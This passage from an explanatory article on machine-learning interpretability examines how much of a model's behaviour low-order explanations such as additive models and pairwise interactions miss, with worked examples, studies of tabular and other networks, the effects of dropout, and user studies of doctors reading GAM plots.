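The analyst can also test an explanation on nearly complete inputs. Kang and colleagues took the full text and removed the parts that each surrogate rated most influential. For long inputs, removing the parts chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by additive methods. In the trolley puzzle, SPEX suggested that many words in an irrelevant final sentence about stretching pushed a small Llama model toward the wrong answer. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, which supports the explanation without using half-masked prompts.

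The objection is weaker when the parts are training examples, because a missing example needs no replacement and a classifier trained on half the data is an ordinary classifier. Butler and colleagues used 300,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 pictures, to find groups of training pictures that jointly influenced a prediction.

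## How much a low-order explanation leaves out

Most of the explanations described so far stop at main effects and pairs. In the worst case, such an explanation accounts for none of the output's variance. One example is the product x₁x₂x₃ of three independent inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If any two inputs are fixed, the output is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is zero. Every main effect and pair effect is therefore zero, and the three-way interaction holds all the variance. A second-order explanation always predicts 0, although the inputs determine the output completely. For a product of 20 such inputs, even an explanation of order 19 would account for none of the variance.

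How much a low-order explanation leaves out also depends on the reference distribution. If each input is +1 nine times out of ten, main effects account for 60% of the variance of the same product, pairwise interactions for 34% and the three-way interaction for 6%.

### A small remainder that decides some cases

A low-order explanation can also fail in a milder way that is harder to notice. Suppose a bank's network uses a missed payment, a recent move and a new job as warning signs. Each applies to 20% of applicants, independently of the others. One or two signs don't change the score, but all three together lower it by 50 points. The rest of the score is the sum of separate effects of other independent inputs, and this sum has a standard deviation of 13.6 points. Main effects and pairwise interactions then account for 95% of the score's variance.

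| Warning signs | Share of applicants | Effect on the network's score | Effect in the second-order explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.2% | 0 | −0.4 |
| One | 38.4% | 0 | +1.6 |
| Two | 9.6% | 0 | −6.4 |
| Three | 0.8% | −50 | −24.4 |

Only 8 applicants in 1,000 have all three signs, but they account for about half of the squared error. An applicant with all three who would score 80 without them gets 30 from the network and 55.6 from the explanation. If the cutoff is 55, the bank refuses this applicant, even though the effects in the explanation add up to a passing score. The explanation also shows a penalty of 6.4 points for applicants with two signs, whom the network doesn't penalise.

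### Low-order shares in trained models

Ferrere and colleagues measured how much of a trained model's variance their estimator for continuous inputs could reproduce with low-order components. They compared neural networks, boosted trees, neural additive models and explainable boosting machines. The last two have only low-order terms, and explainable boosting machines add up small trees for single inputs and ten pairs of inputs. An asterisk marks results for which they used only main effects.

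| Data | Inputs | Neural network | Boosted trees | Explainable boosting machine | Neural additive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bike rentals | 8 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | |
| California house prices | 8 | 0.88* | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94* |
| Census income | 14 | 0.94* | 0.91* | 0.90* | |
| Power grid stability | 12 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00* |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00* |
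| Superconductors | 81 | 0.89* | 0.86* | 0.88* | |

The last two columns show how accurate the estimator is. On the California data, a perfect decomposition would reproduce both of these models completely, but the estimator reached only 0.89 and 0.94, so the missing 11% and 6% are estimation error. The 12% missing for the neural network on the same data may therefore have little to do with high-order interactions.

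Some of the figures may also be too high, because Ferrere and colleagues measured the fit on the rows they had used for fitting. The diabetes data have 768 rows, and the method could choose from 741 basis functions, so the fit of 0.99 is weak evidence.

Main effects alone can misrepresent an input's importance, even when adding pairwise interactions completes the explanation. In the bike rental network, the weekday accounts for about 2% of the total size of the main effects but about 10% of the total size of the SHAP values, which include interactions. This is probably because the weekday matters mostly in combination with the hour, as in the GRANITE example.

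Ferrere and colleagues argue that an explanation shouldn't aim to recover all the variance, because the last few percent are mostly noise that makes the curves jagged. This assumption is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about house prices but risky for an auditor. In the warning-sign example, the missing 5% is a rule the network applies to real applicants.

### Networks with strong interactions

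The same group's work on categorical inputs includes models that main effects describe much less well. Ferrere and colleagues restricted the decomposition to single inputs and obtained these results:

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Variance reproduced by main effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | Boosted trees | 100% | Practically 100% |
| Handwritten digits (probability of a 3) | Neural network | 97% | 54% |
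| Connect-4 positions | Random forest | 82% | 45% |
| Results of the online game Dota 2 | Deep neural network | 59% | 36% |
| Poker hands | Transformer | 98% | 0.3% |

The transformer, a type of network also used for language models, had learned the poker hands almost perfectly, but its main effects explain only 0.3% of the variance in its output, which is what one would expect from fitting 76 unrelated functions to 25,000 rows. This is because a hand contains a pair if two of its cards have the same rank, and knowing the rank of one card doesn't help predict whether another card matches it.

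Poker is still much easier to explain than the product of three ±1 inputs, because terms that each depend on two cards capture most of the structure. Suppose a network only detects whether a hand contains at least two cards of equal rank. Based on the odds of the game, a sum of two-card terms can reproduce about 73% of the variance in the network's output. It misses the rest because it counts every match, while the network gives the same answer for one match or several.

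### Interactions learned from noise

The Dota 2 network was right only 59% of the time, so many of its interactions may have little to do with the game. Networks can learn interactions from pure noise, as Lengerich, Xing and Caruana showed in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) by training networks on 1,500 rows with 25 random inputs and a random output.

To measure these, they fitted shallow trees to the network's outputs and then deeper trees to the remainder. In a test on networks with known interactions, this procedure exaggerated high-order effects when it had only 100 samples, because the shallow trees fitted badly and left too much for the deeper ones. It was more accurate with 1,000 and 10,000 samples. An analyst who evaluates a network at too few inputs can therefore underestimate its low-order share.

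Dropout sets a random selection of inputs or internal activations to zero at each training step. If it removes each input with probability p, a product of k inputs survives with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = ½, a single input keeps half its average effect, a product of two keeps a quarter and a product of four keeps a sixteenth. In the noise experiment, dropout reduced the learned interactions and reduced the high-order ones most.

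Lengerich and colleagues describe this decay as balancing the growing number of possible interactions, but it does so only roughly. With 25 inputs and p = ½, the number of possible effects multiplied by each one's chance of survival is 12.5 for single inputs, 75 for pairs and 288 for triples, and the product keeps growing up to order eight.

Dropout also weakens real interactions. Lengerich and colleagues added k random inputs to a dataset of news documents, and a new category that was correct whenever all k inputs exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.125 for k = 3. On New York bicycle-hire data, where the hour, the day and the week interact, the best rate was zero.

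A network's low-order share therefore depends partly on how it was trained. Ferrere and colleagues used dropout at a rate of 0.1 for the neural networks in the first table and stopped training when the error on held-out data no longer improved. Lengerich and colleagues found that networks tend to learn simple functions first, so stopping early also favours low-order effects. A network trained longer and without dropout might have a lower low-order share on the same data.

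### From tables to other networks

High shares on tabular data are weak evidence about networks for images or language, because people have usually chosen a table's columns so that each one means something by itself. In the poker data, adding a column for the number of matching cards would turn the whole function above into a main effect. Nobody prepares pixels or words this way, so the network has to combine them.

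The available figures fit this explanation. Main effects left out nearly half of the variance for the digit network, and the additive surrogates in the SPEX tests left out more than a third for long texts, although those texts were half masked. The tabular results come from a few public datasets and mostly from small networks, so a low-order explanation may not capture a high share of the variance on other tabular datasets.

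### Checks to report with an explanation

An analyst can find out how much a particular explanation leaves out by comparing it with the network. Four results are worth reporting:

1. The share of variance the explanation captures, measured on new inputs from a stated reference distribution. If the inputs are independent, this also limits the average error of each component. Running the same method on a model without high-order interactions shows how much of the gap is estimation error.
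2. The largest errors, and the inputs where they occur. A random sample needs about 3/q inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up a fraction q of the population. That is 375 inputs for the group with three warning signs and 30,000 for a group of one in 10,000. The analyst can also search for inputs with large errors directly.
3. The errors near the decision threshold, including how many decisions the explanation gets wrong. In the warning-sign example, suppose the rest of the score follows a bell curve around 70. The explanation then gets 2.7% of all decisions wrong, but 24% of those for applicants with all three signs.
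4. The agreement between networks retrained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If a curve rises for one network and falls for another that predicts equally well, the data don't determine its direction.

An explanation of one network can still be correct if the fourth check finds disagreement, and a refused applicant still needs the components of the network that made the decision. But the disagreement means we can't treat the curve as a fact about borrowers in general.

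*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) extends this check beyond a few retrained models. It approximates the Rashomon set, which is the whole set of additive models that predict nearly as well as the best one, and lets users explore and modify the curves. This gives a domain expert some choice among models of similar accuracy. According to the paper, however, models in the set can use many different combinations of inputs, and it is unclear how a person could understand them all.

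### Whether people read the plots correctly

An explanation can pass all four checks and still fail if people misread it. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested how well twelve doctors at a German university hospital could read the plots of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from main effects and pairwise interactions. After a ten-minute video, each doctor answered questions about eight of the plots.

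The doctors read individual values correctly 91% of the time and judged 83% of yes-or-no statements correctly, such as whether the risk rises above a certain breathing rate. Guessing would give 50%, so 83% is the score they would get by knowing about two thirds of the answers and guessing the rest. They typically rated their confidence as "certain", which suggests that they didn't notice many of their mistakes. They made no more errors with plots of two inputs than with plots of one, but they complained about weak signals in two-input plots and about curves that fluctuated.

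The doctors also had to decide which plots the model should keep. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different standards, with some doctors accepting only plots that matched their medical knowledge and others keeping most plots and planning to treat the predictions with caution. The outcome of an expert review may therefore depend heavily on which experts take part.

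In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), 57 participants rated how much mental effort it took to read plots from a set of 144. A simple model based on the number of kinks in a curve could predict the ratings. This is a reason to prefer smooth curves, but smoothing can also remove real features of the network.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested plots that show an input's effect under stated conditions. The 25 participants, who ranged from novices to experts, answered five warm-up questions about an artificial model with 83.2% accuracy. The similarity to the doctors' 83% is probably a coincidence, since the questions and plots were different.

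According to *NODE-GAM* (2021), a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues found that people answered questions more accurately and with less mental effort using an additive model than using SHAP. People may value simpler approximations less. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), doctors rated linear approximations of a neural network as the least useful kind of evidence about it, although computer scientists had expected them to increase doctors' confidence considerably.

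Reading the plots correctly doesn't reveal effects they omit. Someone who understood every main effect and pairwise interaction in the warning-sign example would still expect the bank to approve the applicant with a score of 30.

### How many plots a person can review

The number of plots is also a problem. A network with 20 inputs has 210 main effects and pairwise interactions, and one with 81 inputs, like the superconductor network, has 3,321. Hegselmann and colleagues reduced their model to 68 plots so that people could review it in a reasonable time, but tested only eight to keep the questionnaire short. They did not measure how many plots a doctor could handle.

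Nearly all of the accuracy lost in the reduction came from removing inputs. With 714 inputs, the model had an 87.2% chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. With 34 inputs and all 561 pairs of inputs available, this fell to 85.2%. Keeping only 34 of the pairs lowered it to 85.0%.

Some of the 68 plots contain overlapping information. The model used both a total score for a patient's level of consciousness and the individual scores that make it up, each with its own plot. Hegselmann and colleagues found that such plots have to be read together, so a doctor who reviews them one at a time could misjudge the effect of a patient's condition.
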